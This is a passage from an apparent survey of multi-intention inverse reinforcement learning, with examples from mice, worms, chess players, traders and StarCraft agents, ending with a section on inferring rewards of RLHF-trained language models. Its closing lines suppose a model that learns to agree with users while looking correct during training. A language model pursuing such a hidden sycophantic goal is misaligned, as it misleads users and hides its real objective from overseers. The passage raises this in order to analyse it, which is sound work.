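Suppose a trajectory contains three decisions, each with probability 0.8 under the first cluster's reward and 0.4 under the second's, and the two clusters are equally common. All three decisions together have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 under the first reward and 0.4³ = 0.064 under the second, so the probability that the trajectory belongs to the first cluster is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.064) = 0.89. If only a fifth of trajectories belonged to the first cluster, that probability would be 0.67.

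The next step refits each reward to all the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities:

maximise over θⱼ: Σᵢ βᵢⱼ log P(τᵢ | θⱼ)

The trajectory in the example counts as 0.89 of a trajectory for the first reward and 0.11 for the second. Each cluster's new share is the average of the trajectories' probabilities of belonging to it. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

The rewards affect the assignments only through the policies they produce, so potential shaping doesn't change the assignments, but the method can't separate agents that have different goals and act alike. The method clusters policies, and the reward limits which policies a cluster can have. If each action in each state has its own reward, there is hardly any limit, and EM with a table of action probabilities for each cluster should work about as well. Rajasekaran and colleagues did not test such a table.

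EM can also converge to a poor solution. If two rewards start out identical, every trajectory fits both equally well, so they stay identical. In one experiment, Rajasekaran and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters, two, and it still often put every demonstration into one.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes earlier work that used EM to sort students into subtypes by their learning behaviour. That work represented each situation with 17 discrete features, and most methods that handle several intentions are also limited to discrete states.

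### When the number of clusters is unknown

Choi and Kim, whose work on Bayesian IRL appeared earlier, published a method in 2012 that doesn't fix the number of clusters. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings of any size. The usual way to picture this prior is a restaurant in which each new customer tends to join a busy table but sometimes starts an empty one. With n trajectories already seated, the chances are

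existing cluster k: nₖ / (n + α), new cluster: α / (n + α)

where nₖ is the number of trajectories in cluster k. With 50 trajectories and α = 3, the value that Rajasekaran and colleagues used, a cluster of 25 has a prior probability of 47% and a new cluster has about 6%. The algorithm then multiplies these by how well each cluster's reward explains the trajectory. A new cluster starts with a random reward and survives only if it explains something better than the existing ones do.

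Choi and Kim's method searches for the rewards by random sampling. Rajasekaran and colleagues instead improve each reward by a single step before reassigning the trajectories, and regularly discard clusters with little support. On an eight-by-eight grid with three reward functions, their method found the right number of clusters after 7 rounds on average, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's. However, there was only one trajectory per reward function, so the correct clustering put each trajectory in its own cluster. The test didn't measure whether either method can group trajectories that belong together.

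Rajasekaran and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could find driving strategies without labels. They wrote two policies, an aggressive one that cuts in front of other cars and an evasive one that keeps away from them, and generated 25 demonstrations of each. The algorithm started with many clusters and reached the correct two in under 20 rounds. In a more realistic simulator, again with 25 demonstrations per style, it returned five clusters, containing 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. The two large ones were the evasive and aggressive styles. The researchers attribute the other ten demonstrations to inconsistencies in the controller that generated them. They are probably right, but they knew there were two styles because they had programmed them. Someone observing unknown drivers would have to decide whether the clusters represented two strategies or five.

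The fit to the data doesn't show how many rewards are needed either. Rajasekaran and colleagues found that several rewards explained the driving far better than one did, but they measured this on the same demonstrations they had used for learning. Adding rewards can hardly make the best fit to those demonstrations worse.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also lets the number of rewards grow, but replaces the fixed features with a neural network that all the rewards share. Ramponi and colleagues (2020) published a batch method, which works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) place this method among the EM methods that typically need to know the number of clusters and depend on hand-picked features.

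#### Clustering first, rewards afterwards

Mone and colleagues argue for clustering trajectories by behaviour before learning rewards. Their method, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, clusters them, and then learns one reward per cluster. It chooses the number of clusters by looking for groupings that stay stable when the settings change. They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns clusters and rewards together, and with k-means on the raw trajectories. The data came from five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations from each of three or six trained policies. The table gives the NMI scores.

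| Robot | True groups | K-means | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

K-means and Ess-InfoGAIL were given the correct number of groups, and Ess-InfoGAIL was also given a few labelled examples. CoMI-IRL was given neither. Setting Ess-InfoGAIL to find six groups of Hopper trajectories instead of three lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.58.

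This is good evidence that an algorithm can find groups without learning rewards. It is weaker evidence that behaviour is generally the better basis for grouping, since k-means also used behaviour and did worse than Ess-InfoGAIL on two of the five robots. Much of the gain must come from the neural network. Each group also came from a single trained policy, so an algorithm could succeed by recognising that policy's particular way of moving.

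The Reacher result shows how much the score depends on what counts as a strategy. Reacher is a jointed arm, and the six labels were six behaviours that the experimenters had trained. CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters, because the arm could carry out each behaviour with its elbow bent either way. Splitting six equal groups exactly in half gives an NMI of

log₂ 6 / { ½ [ log₂ 6 + log₂ 12 ] } = 0.84

which is the score in the table. So the clusters may have contained no mistakes at all, apart from being finer than the labels. The true reward depends only on the position of the fingertip, so it can't distinguish the two elbow positions, just as a reward on the goal couldn't distinguish the two routes round the wall.

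The learned rewards could be inaccurate even when the clusters were correct. For Hopper, the clusters were perfect, but the learned rewards were at an average EPIC distance of 0.56 from the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A shared goal and a personal style

Since both elbow positions serve the same goal, one could describe them by a reward for the goal plus a smaller reward for the style. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split the reward for each strategy i in this way:

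Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

R₀ is the task reward that all the demonstrators share, Sᵢ is the strategy-only reward, and αᵢ is its weight. Behaviour alone doesn't determine how the total reward divides between R₀ and αᵢSᵢ, because adding any amount to R₀ and subtracting it from each αᵢSᵢ leaves the totals unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise large strategy-only rewards, which pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀. If three equally weighted strategies had total rewards of 5, 4 and 3 for the same action, the task reward would be 4 and the strategy-only rewards 1, 0 and −1.

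The algorithm needs a label for the strategy used in each demonstration, so it describes strategies that somebody has already identified. In a simulation with 20 ways of balancing a pole on a cart, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one. The correlation was only 0.51 for a single reward learned from all the demonstrations without separating the task from the strategies. The evidence for the strategy-only rewards is weaker. Their average correlation with the true preferences was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for a separate reward learned from each strategy's demonstrations. The one-sided p-value for this difference is 0.043, or about 0.086 in a two-sided test.

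For the table-tennis test, Chen and colleagues asked ten students to guide a robot arm by hand through push, slice and topspin strokes. They kept only recordings in which the ball came back over the net and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it, and it returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The three strokes also looked different, with a quick tilt of the paddle for slice and a quick upward movement for topspin.

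To check the task reward, the experimenters altered recordings of successful returns so that the ball appeared to miss. The average task reward was 1.476 for the originals and 1.284 for the altered versions, and the reported test statistic implies that all nine originals scored higher than their altered versions. The learned task reward therefore depended on whether the shot succeeded. The full rewards also preserved enough of each style for the robot to reproduce it, which is a useful test of a reward. But a robot that copied the students' movements might have done the same, and Chen and colleagues did not test one. Because the three strokes were chosen in advance and untypical examples were removed, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method could discover strategies.

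### Worms on a temperature gradient

In animals, researchers can also test a supposed strategy by removing a neuron and seeing whether the strategy disappears. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) did this with the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. When placed on a plate that is warmer at one end, worms raised at 20°C with food head for 20°C, while those raised at 20°C without food avoid that temperature.

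The experimenters put 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates covering 14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C and tracked them for an hour. They described a worm's state by the temperature T and its rate of change dT, because a worm can't perceive its position on the plate. Their model assumes that a worm tends to carry on as it was going and deviates when the next state is worth it:

π(s′|s) ∝ P(s′|s) exp( v(s′) )

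P describes the movement expected from momentum alone, and v is the value of a state. If momentum makes two next states equally likely and v is 1 higher for one of them, the worm enters that state 73% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated v by maximum likelihood, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring states.

In this study "strategy" means the value function. The reward shows which states the worms prefer, and the value function also shows how they get there. A worm could reach 20°C by favouring any warming when it is too cold and any cooling when it is too hot, or by favouring temperatures near 20°C whatever the rate of change. The fed worms' value function showed a third pattern, in which colder worms preferred faster warming. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this directed migration. They also saw a preference for keeping the temperature constant, which they call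 isothermal migration.

The value function passed several checks. In nine-fold cross-validation, a model with both T and dT predicted the fed worms' next states better than one with T alone (p = 0.0002). The experimenters also shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times while preserving how smoothly they varied, and both patterns were weaker in the shuffled data. This rules out random wandering as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the two patterns are separate strategies. Because the analysis pooled many worms, every worm may have done both, or some may have headed for 20°C while others followed lines of constant temperature.

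The interventions are more convincing. Starved worms lost directed migration but kept isothermal migration, so the two patterns are separable. Worms without AFD neurons moved towards the cold, and their value function no longer depended on dT. Other experiments had already shown that AFD neurons respond to the rate of temperature change, so one would expect this loss. The match is imperfect because AWC neurons also sense that rate, and removing them changed little. A table of how worms at each temperature adjust their rate of warming might have shown the same patterns without a value function, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not make that comparison.

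### When the reward changes along the way

A single value function averages over the whole hour, so it would hide a worm's change of strategy halfway through. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward switch within a trajectory. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), assumes that an animal has a few reward functions, or intentions, and makes Boltzmann choices under whichever is active. The probability of each next intention depends only on the current one.

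EM now has to assign individual decisions to rewards, and it uses neighbouring decisions to do so. In the earlier example, the first reward had a probability of 0.89 after three decisions. If an intention persists from one decision to the next 90% of the time, this probability drops to 0.81 before the fourth decision. If the fourth action has a probability of 0.8 under the second reward and 0.4 under the first, the first reward still has a probability of 0.68, so a single odd action isn't enough to infer a change of intention. The full algorithm also uses later decisions.

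#### Mice in a labyrinth

The main test used Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes, one of which had a water port. Ten mice had restricted access to water beforehand and ten did not, and each group had seven hours in the labyrinth. Zhu and colleagues used 200 trajectories from the water-restricted mice and 207 from the others, and held out a fifth of each set for testing.

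Zhu and colleagues compared HIQL with dynamic IRL (Ashwood and colleagues, 2022), in which the reward changes gradually. HIQL assigned higher probability to the held-out choices in both groups, and for the restricted mice it improved more as the number of rewards increased. Zhu and colleagues conclude that mice probably switch abruptly between intentions. However, in a simulated grid, HIQL outperformed dynamic IRL even when each had only one reward and so could not switch. Part of HIQL's advantage in the labyrinth may therefore come from how it infers a reward.

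Zhu and colleagues chose the number of rewards using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters, and arrived at two for each group of mice. In the water-restricted mice, one reward led straight to the water and was more likely early in a trajectory, while the other led back to the entrance. The unrestricted mice had no water-seeking reward. Instead, one reward kept them wandering around the labyrinth, and the other again led to the entrance. Because the experimenters controlled access to water, this difference supports calling the water-seeking reward "thirsty". Zhu and colleagues called the reward for returning to the entrance "tired", but that name has no comparable support because they had no measure of fatigue.

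The held-out scores are evidence that the mice's behaviour switches, but not that the mice switch between reward functions. HIQL allows a separate reward for every action in every state, so a model that switched between two tables of action probabilities, with no rewards, should predict about as well.

#### Mice choosing between two spouts

In another dataset, nine mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The experimenters switched sides once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and made at least 75% of its recent choices correctly. Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the last three choices and their outcomes, because that length of history gave the best predictions on held-out data. Models with several intentions predicted held-out choices substantially better than a model with one.

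BIC allowed either two or three intentions, and they chose three because it made more biological sense:

- "exploitation" repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that did not;
- "disengaged" repeats a choice that paid but chooses at random after one that did not;
- "exploration" switches sides whatever happened.

Exploitation, exploration and disengagement describe policies, and one can identify them from the switching rates without knowing any reward. The mice were right on 86% of trials when exploiting, 64% when disengaged and 56% when exploring. This pattern is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence for the labels, because the algorithm inferred the intentions from the same choices and outcomes. The timing is better evidence, since the mice explored mainly just after the experimenters had switched which side was correct.

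### Several rewards or one memory?

The water port in the labyrinth gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that valued water equally at all times would have good reason to leave after drinking and come back later. A model whose state records only the mouse's location needs one reward for approaching the port and another for leaving it. A single reward might explain both if the state also recorded the time since the last drink.

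The same problem arises for every model of this kind. If z stands for the active reward, the model predicts

P(a | history) = Σ_z P(z | history) π_z(a | s)

The right-hand side depends only on the history and the current state, so it is also a single policy with memory. Behavioural data therefore cannot show that an animal switches between rewards if a policy with memory makes identical predictions. In the secretary problem, an agent that counts candidates rejects the first two and hires the third. A switching model given only the candidates' positions could describe this as an intention to reject followed by an intention to hire, although the agent follows one rule throughout.

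A single reward can also depend on what has already happened. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer rewards of this kind, such as one given for reaching a place only after visiting another. For the spouts, the three-trial state already has 64 possible values, and each extra trial multiplies that by four. The three intentions may therefore partly be a compact summary of what happened more than three trials ago.

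*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines switching with memory in a model called SWIRL. The chance of a switch depends on the animal's location as well as its current reward, so a mouse next to the port it has just used can be likely to seek something else. Within each intention, the reward and the policy can depend on several recent states. On two animal datasets, SWIRL outperformed versions without this dependence on history, including a close relative of HIQL.

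Ke and colleagues also relate SWIRL to the autoregressive hidden Markov model, which neuroscientists already use to divide behaviour into segments without inferring rewards. If each action leads to exactly one next state and different actions lead to different states, SWIRL without its memory makes the same kind of predictions as the older model, which then amounts to copying the animal's policy in each segment. One of their two animal datasets meets these conditions, so any advantage of SWIRL there must come from its memory or from how it fits the policies.

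A newer model, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network to summarise the whole trajectory so far and infer which reward is active. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, compared it with SWIRL on 238 trajectories of 500 steps from the water-restricted mice. In five-fold cross-validation, the held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, PRISM typically gave the mice's actual choices a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. But PRISM's network receives the action at each step as an input. If the test used the same inputs, the network had already seen the action it was helping to predict, which would inflate PRISM's score.

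PRISM's fit improved as the number of rewards increased, then levelled off at four. Sheng and colleagues used three, partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and returning home, and partly to match SWIRL. The agreement between SWIRL and PRISM on three is therefore not strong evidence for that number. Sheng and colleagues named the rewards "water", "home" and "explore". HIQL had needed only two for mice from the same water-restricted group, with the trip to the entrance labelled "tired".

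A simulation by Sheng and colleagues shows that predictive success can reveal little about the mechanism. An agent walks towards a goal and counts the barriers it meets. Its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points with each barrier, up to 90%. HIQL cannot represent the count, yet its held-out likelihood was close to PRISM's. HIQL did worse than PRISM at recovering what the agent valued after giving up, but one can check that only in a simulation.

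With real animals, an intervention would be more informative than a model fit with a slightly higher likelihood. For example, an experimenter could let some mice drink before they enter the labyrinth and test whether the "water" reward becomes less active while the policy under it stays the same. If the policy changed, it would be harder to argue that the mice were switching between fixed rewards.

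Inferred rewards can also be checked against brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divided video of freely moving mice into short units of movement, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred a reward from their sequence. The inferred reward correlated with the mice's dopamine levels at about 0.3. This is independent evidence because the inference did not use dopamine data, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Dopamine might also correlate just as well with how often the mice performed each movement.

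*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) makes that comparison easier to set up, because its method first learns recurring patterns of movement and then computes a changing reward from them. An experimenter could correlate both the patterns and the reward with the same dopamine recording to see whether the reward explains anything the patterns don't.

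## When do descriptions of behaviour do as well or better?

The direct comparisons mostly used simple totals and averages to describe behaviour. Researchers who were not trying to infer rewards have built much stronger descriptions. The main experiments with these descriptions do not include a reward-based method, so they show how much behaviour can reveal, but not that it works better than learned rewards. They also help to identify when inferring a reward is least likely to be worth the effort.

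### Recognising chess players

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, tried to identify chess players from their moves. They trained a neural network on 63.7 million fast games by 16,181 amateurs on the website Lichess. The network takes the board before and after each of a player's moves and turns the whole game into 512 numbers. Training moves each game's numbers closer to the average for the same player's other games and further from the averages for other players.

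To identify a player, the researchers average the vectors of 100 of that player's games, do the same with 100 separate games by each candidate, and pick the candidate whose average is closest. They usually drop the opening, up to about move 15, because many players repeat memorised sequences there. Their baseline is a simple tally of five consecutive moves from each game.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Tally of five moves | Learned embedding |
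|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs new to the network, no opening | 2,844 | 24.4% | 86.0% |
| The same amateurs, whole games | 2,844 | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| Amateurs with at least 1,000 games, no opening | 41,184 | 8.5% | 54% |
| High-ranked players, no opening | 2,157 | 3.9% | 30.8% |

Both methods describe behaviour, but in the first row one is more than three times as accurate as the other. A poor score for one behavioural description is therefore weak evidence about behavioural descriptions in general. The behavioural vectors in the grid and combat experiments were more like the tally than the embedding.

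Several features of chess favour descriptions of behaviour over learned rewards. All the players want to win, so a reward for winning cannot distinguish them, just as a reward on the goal could not distinguish the two routes round the wall. The rules are the same for everyone, so a model of the environment does not help identify the player. Data are also plentiful, since 100 games contain a few thousand decisions even without the openings. For one rule in the secretary problem, behaviour overtook rewards only when records were long.

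IRL would also take a lot of computation here, because chess has far too many positions for exact planning and the observer would need a separate reward for each of 2,844 candidates. An earlier method that trained a separate move-prediction model for each player already needed thousands of games per player, and it identified the right player only 55.2% of the time among 400 candidates, compared with 95.3% for the embedding. A reward with style features, such as a liking for exchanges, might do well, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not test one.

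#### What the embedding captured

Accuracy was 92.6% among players rated close to 1900, so differences in skill do not explain the result. Openings explain more of it. On a t-SNE map of high-ranked players, where a player appeared closely matched their preferred first moves. The network had not seen the openings, but it had seen the boards that resulted from them, and the arrangement of pawns at move 15 still reveals a lot about how the game began.

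McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the embeddings of the two sets were as far apart as those of two different players. So the embedding partly describes the kind of game a player gets into, and a player who changed openings might be mistaken for someone else. This makes it harder to recognise a person, but it could help an observer recognise a strategy, if the observer counts the choice of opening as part of a strategy.

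The test shares a weakness with the test on futures accounts. The researchers divided each player's games at random, so games from the same evening can be on both sides of the comparison.

### Embeddings that help an opponent

A description of an agent should also be useful to whoever plays against it. In *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) trained a network to turn one episode of an agent's play into a vector. They used two objectives: the vector should help a second network predict the agent's actions in a different episode, and two episodes by the same agent should have closer vectors than episodes by different agents.

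They tested the vectors on 25 simulated four-legged robots that wrestle each other, keeping ten out of the training data. For five of these unseen robots, the average distance between vectors of the same robot was 0.21 times the distance between vectors of different robots when the network was trained both to predict actions and to tell agents apart. The ratio was 0.23 when it was trained only to predict actions and 0.27 when it was trained only to tell agents apart. In a second game, where a speaker sends a listener short messages about which landmark to approach, the ratio for unseen listeners was between 0.82 and 0.86. The vectors therefore separated the wrestlers well but the listeners only slightly.

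The listeners were a hard test for any method. Every listener was rewarded for ending up near the landmark, so the true reward would be the same for all of them. They differed because of the speakers they had trained with, whose messages had certain bits blocked. Grover and colleagues mention IRL as another way to imitate an agent, but leave all methods except direct copying to future work.

The embeddings did help in play. A new wrestler that received its opponent's embedding won 67% of its matches against one trained without embeddings. In a separate check, wrestlers did worse when given the wrong opponent's embedding, so at least part of the benefit came from information about the opponent.

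Later work has relaxed the data requirements and changed the test. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) infers the other agents' policies from the controlled agent's own observations and actions, because that agent often can't see what its opponents observe. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) judges an embedding mainly by how well it predicts payoffs. This test suits a player choosing a response, who can ignore differences in style that never affect the result.

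### Putting a strategy into words

Descriptions of behaviour can be readable too. A reward may be easier to read than an embedding of 512 numbers, from which a person can't tell what the agent is doing, but behaviour can also be described in a formal language. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) describes strategies in temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until".

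They set up battles in the video game StarCraft II in which the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. Capturing another building, the Starport, gives the agent aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down. The researchers recorded 1,000 games by each of three agents: an expert program with hand-written rules, a program trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that moved at random. They described the games using 51 features, such as whether the command centre has defenders and whether ground units are attacking.

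Their method first turns each game into a vector. It uses discounted totals for features of the situation, as a feature expectation does. For features of the agent's actions, it records which tend to follow which. Each time action u occurs before action v, the method gives the pair a score of e⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of steps between them. It then averages these scores over the game. If v occurs one step and three steps after u, the average is (0.37 + 0.05)/2 = 0.21. This keeps some of the information about order that feature expectations discard.

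Agglomerative clustering then groups the vectors, and a search finds formulas for each group. One template is

F( C AND X( G[0, d; r](A) ) )

which means that at some point condition C holds, and from the next step the agent does A for at least a share r of the following period of length d. Another template describes an action that continues until a goal is reached. The search prefers formulas that are true much more often in the cluster's games than in the random agent's. This resembles the baseline suggested for the combat game, because it uses random play to allow for what the environment produces by itself.

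The method found four clusters in the expert's games. In one, the expert captured the Starport and attacked the command centre with aircraft while the ground units stayed still. The formula for attacking with aircraft once they were present was true in all of that cluster's games and almost none of the random games. The formulas for all four clusters match the expert's written rules.

The match is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. Sequeira and colleagues chose the features partly by consulting the expert's rules, so the features could already express those rules. They also compared the formulas with the rules by reading them, not by computing a score. The clusters partly reflect the starting conditions, since the expert followed a single list of rules throughout. In the cluster of direct attacks, for example, the command centre was undefended at some point in every game, compared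 with 52% of the random agent's games. About half of the scenarios began without defenders, so the formula may describe the scenario more than a choice by the expert.

### Orders without names

Most of the methods described so far require data that show which actions came from the same agent, but public market data usually list orders without traders' identities. IRL works poorly on such data because a single decision provides little evidence about a reward. In the earlier clustering example, one decision would raise the first reward's probability only from 0.5 to 0.67.

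Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023), in *K-SHAP*, group such records in three steps:

1. Train one model, the "world policy", to predict the action from the market's state, using everybody's orders together.
2. For each record, calculate how much each feature of the state contributed to the prediction.
3. Run k-means on these contributions.

The second step uses SHAP values, a method from game theory that reveals the features to the model one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Suppose the model predicts an order of 0 shares before any features are revealed, a purchase of 6 given only the price trend, a sale of 2 given only the gap between the price and the stock's estimated value, and a purchase of 5 given both. The trend adds 6 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its contribution is 6.5. The gap's contribution is −1.5, and the two sum to the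 prediction of 5. All contributions are in the units of the action, so a feature can't dominate the clustering merely because its values are large.

In a simulated market with known strategies, the NMI scores were as follows.

| Strategies in the market | K-means on raw records | Several policies fitted by EM | K-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 4, including random traders | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
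| 5, including three similar ones | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 6, including both of these | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

All the methods were given the number of strategies. K-SHAP was clearly the best, though it became less accurate when several traders followed price trends over different periods. In two markets with one rational and one irrational trader, it scored at most 0.01. Compressing the contributions to two dimensions first raised the scores to 0.35 and 0.20.

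Coletta and colleagues adapted the competing EM method from an IRL clustering method by Ramponi and colleagues, replacing its reward learning with imitation of the agents' actions because the records were anonymous. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using behaviour and provides no evidence about learned rewards.

The test on real orders for three NASDAQ stocks had no labels to check the clusters against, so it measured how much they improved the prediction of orders. Training a separate network on each K-SHAP cluster reduced the error by 19% to 36%, while using the EM method's clusters reduced it by 43% to 53%. These reductions don't show that the clusters are strategies, because separating large purchases from large sales would also make the orders within each group easier to predict.

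### Tit-for-tat and the missing history

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A well-known strategy for repeated play is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Against an opponent who always cooperates, tit-for-tat cooperates in every round, just as an unconditional cooperator does. Neither a tally of moves nor a reward function learned from them can then distinguish the two, however long they play. The opponent's first defection distinguishes them, because tit-for-tat defects in the next round. If the opponent defects by accident in 5% of rounds, the chance that it does so early enough for tit-for-tat to respond is 62% in a match of 20 rounds and 92% in one of 50. An experimenter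 who can control the opponent should make it defect.

Even with such an opponent, the description has to include history. If the MDP leaves it out, the repeated game has only one state, so a reward over states is a single number. Both moves are then equally good for every agent, and the reward cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. A reward with one number per action can express how often an agent cooperates, but not when. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates about 70% of the time against someone who defects at random in 30% of rounds, and so does an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates 70% of the time. A plain tally of actions cannot distinguish these two agents either.

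Adding the opponent's last move to the state fixes the tally at once. Tit-for-tat cooperates after 100% of cooperations and 0% of defections, while the other agent cooperates 70% of the time after both. A reward over states may still fail. Let the state be both players' last moves, and suppose again that the opponent defects at random. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γE[ V(a, o) ]

where o is the opponent's next move. The term that depends on the agent's action a is the same in every state, so the best move cannot depend on what the opponent just did. The reward can fit tit-for-tat only by making both moves equally good. A separate reward for each action in each state would work, because it can reward defecting after a defection, but that is close to writing out the policy.

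Learned embeddings can have the same problem. Grover and colleagues average over an agent's observation-action pairs, which loses their order, and they leave policies with memory to future work.

Coletta and colleagues tested K-SHAP on the prisoner's dilemma, but did not include tit-for-tat. With no state, K-SHAP could not separate agents that always cooperate from agents that always defect, although their moves alone would distinguish them. It separated them perfectly when the state included the round number and the opponent's previous move. This was easy if the two types were playing each other, because after the first round only the defector would see an opponent who had just cooperated.

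They also paired unconditional cooperation with an agent that reverses its own previous move every round. K-SHAP reached an NMI of 0.35, and 75% of records belonged to the majority strategy in their cluster. These scores are almost exactly what we would expect if one cluster held the moves that the reversing agent made after defecting, and the other held everything else. If so, K-SHAP grouped the reversing agent's defections with the other agent's cooperation. This can happen because the SHAP values explain the model's prediction for a state, so opposite actions in the same state get the same explanation. Coletta and colleagues acknowledge that identical states are a problem and suggest training several world policies.

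### Do these descriptions survive a change of environment?

The main counterargument in favour of learned rewards is that they transfer better to new surroundings. A classifier trained on behaviour may learn to recognise an agent's surroundings instead of the agent.

In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) aim to describe how an agent's actions depend on states, without relying on where the agent happened to go or which actions it used most. They fit a code of 64 numbers to each episode, and the code adjusts a shared network that predicts actions from states. For a new episode, they freeze the network and search for the code that best explains the agent's choices. They train without labels, then check whether a simple classifier can identify the agent from its code in different conditions.

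In the largest test with a simulated hopping robot, this method identified every policy correctly after the shift, while three other methods were right 76%, 62% and 50% of the time. That result comes from only two training runs. In a test with real Formula 1 drivers, the methods were trained on other tracks and tested on the Monaco Grand Prix. This method identified the driver correctly 19.0% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the next best and 11.9% for a tally of state-action combinations. If the data covered a full grid of 20 drivers, guessing would be right 5% of the time. Some of each driver's style therefore seems to carry over to a new track, but not enough to identify most drivers.

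The method did worse on chess, where it scored 50.2% on new kinds of games and a more conventional embedding scored 69.6%. Kang and Narasimhan suggest that conventional methods remain competitive when habits, such as repeated openings, identify an agent. The earlier experiment provides a different test, because its high-ranked chess players follow the same rules as amateurs but play much better. Accuracy was 31% for high-ranked players, still eight times the baseline's, compared with 86% for amateurs.

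None of this shows that a learned reward would have done better. Formula 1 drivers all want to finish quickly, so inferring that goal at Monaco would not tell them apart. Learned rewards should work better when agents want different things and the environment changes, as in the coloured corridor. MacGlashan and Littman's grid experiment supports this, but it measured imitation.

Behavioural descriptions can also refer to relations instead of places. "Capture the Starport, then attack with aircraft" would make sense on any StarCraft map. Sequeira and colleagues list transfer to new environments as an advantage of temporal logic, though they did not test it. A fair test would give agents different goals, give both kinds of classifier the same relational features, and train them on some layouts and test them on others.

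## What can be inferred about language models this way?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *rePIRL* (2026) treats this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to that text to give the next state. The transitions are therefore known exactly, which is rarely the case when the agent is a trader or a mouse. A simpler version treats the prompt as the only state and the whole reply as a single action, so there are no later actions to plan.

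Sometimes the reward is known too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model against a reward model, as in the summarisation experiment, and penalise it for producing text very different from what it produced before this training. A researcher who runs this training can infer a reward from the finished model's replies and compare it with the reward used in training, a check that was not available in the studies of people and animals.

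The penalty for straying also gives a formula for the reward. If the training reaches its optimum,

R(x, y) = β log[ π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + c(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, π₀ and π₁ are the model before and after training, β is the strength of the penalty, and c(x) is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Suppose training raises the probability of one reply from 1% to 4% and lowers that of another from 2% to 1%. The first reply's reward is then higher by β × (log 4 − log ½), or about 2.1β.

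*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this relation, which means that the reward measures how training changed the model's behaviour. Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can compute the reward directly. IRL is needed only when the replies alone are available. Potential shaping can still move reward between tokens within a reply, so behaviour determines the score of a whole reply better than the scores of its tokens.

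### Training reward, behaviour and goal

A researcher who says that IRL has revealed a language model's objective could mean that the inferred reward matches the training reward, that it predicts what the model will write, or that the model pursues it as a goal. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose training rewards correct answers, and in every training prompt the user already believes the correct answer. One model learns to be correct and another learns to agree with the user, but they write the same replies to these prompts.

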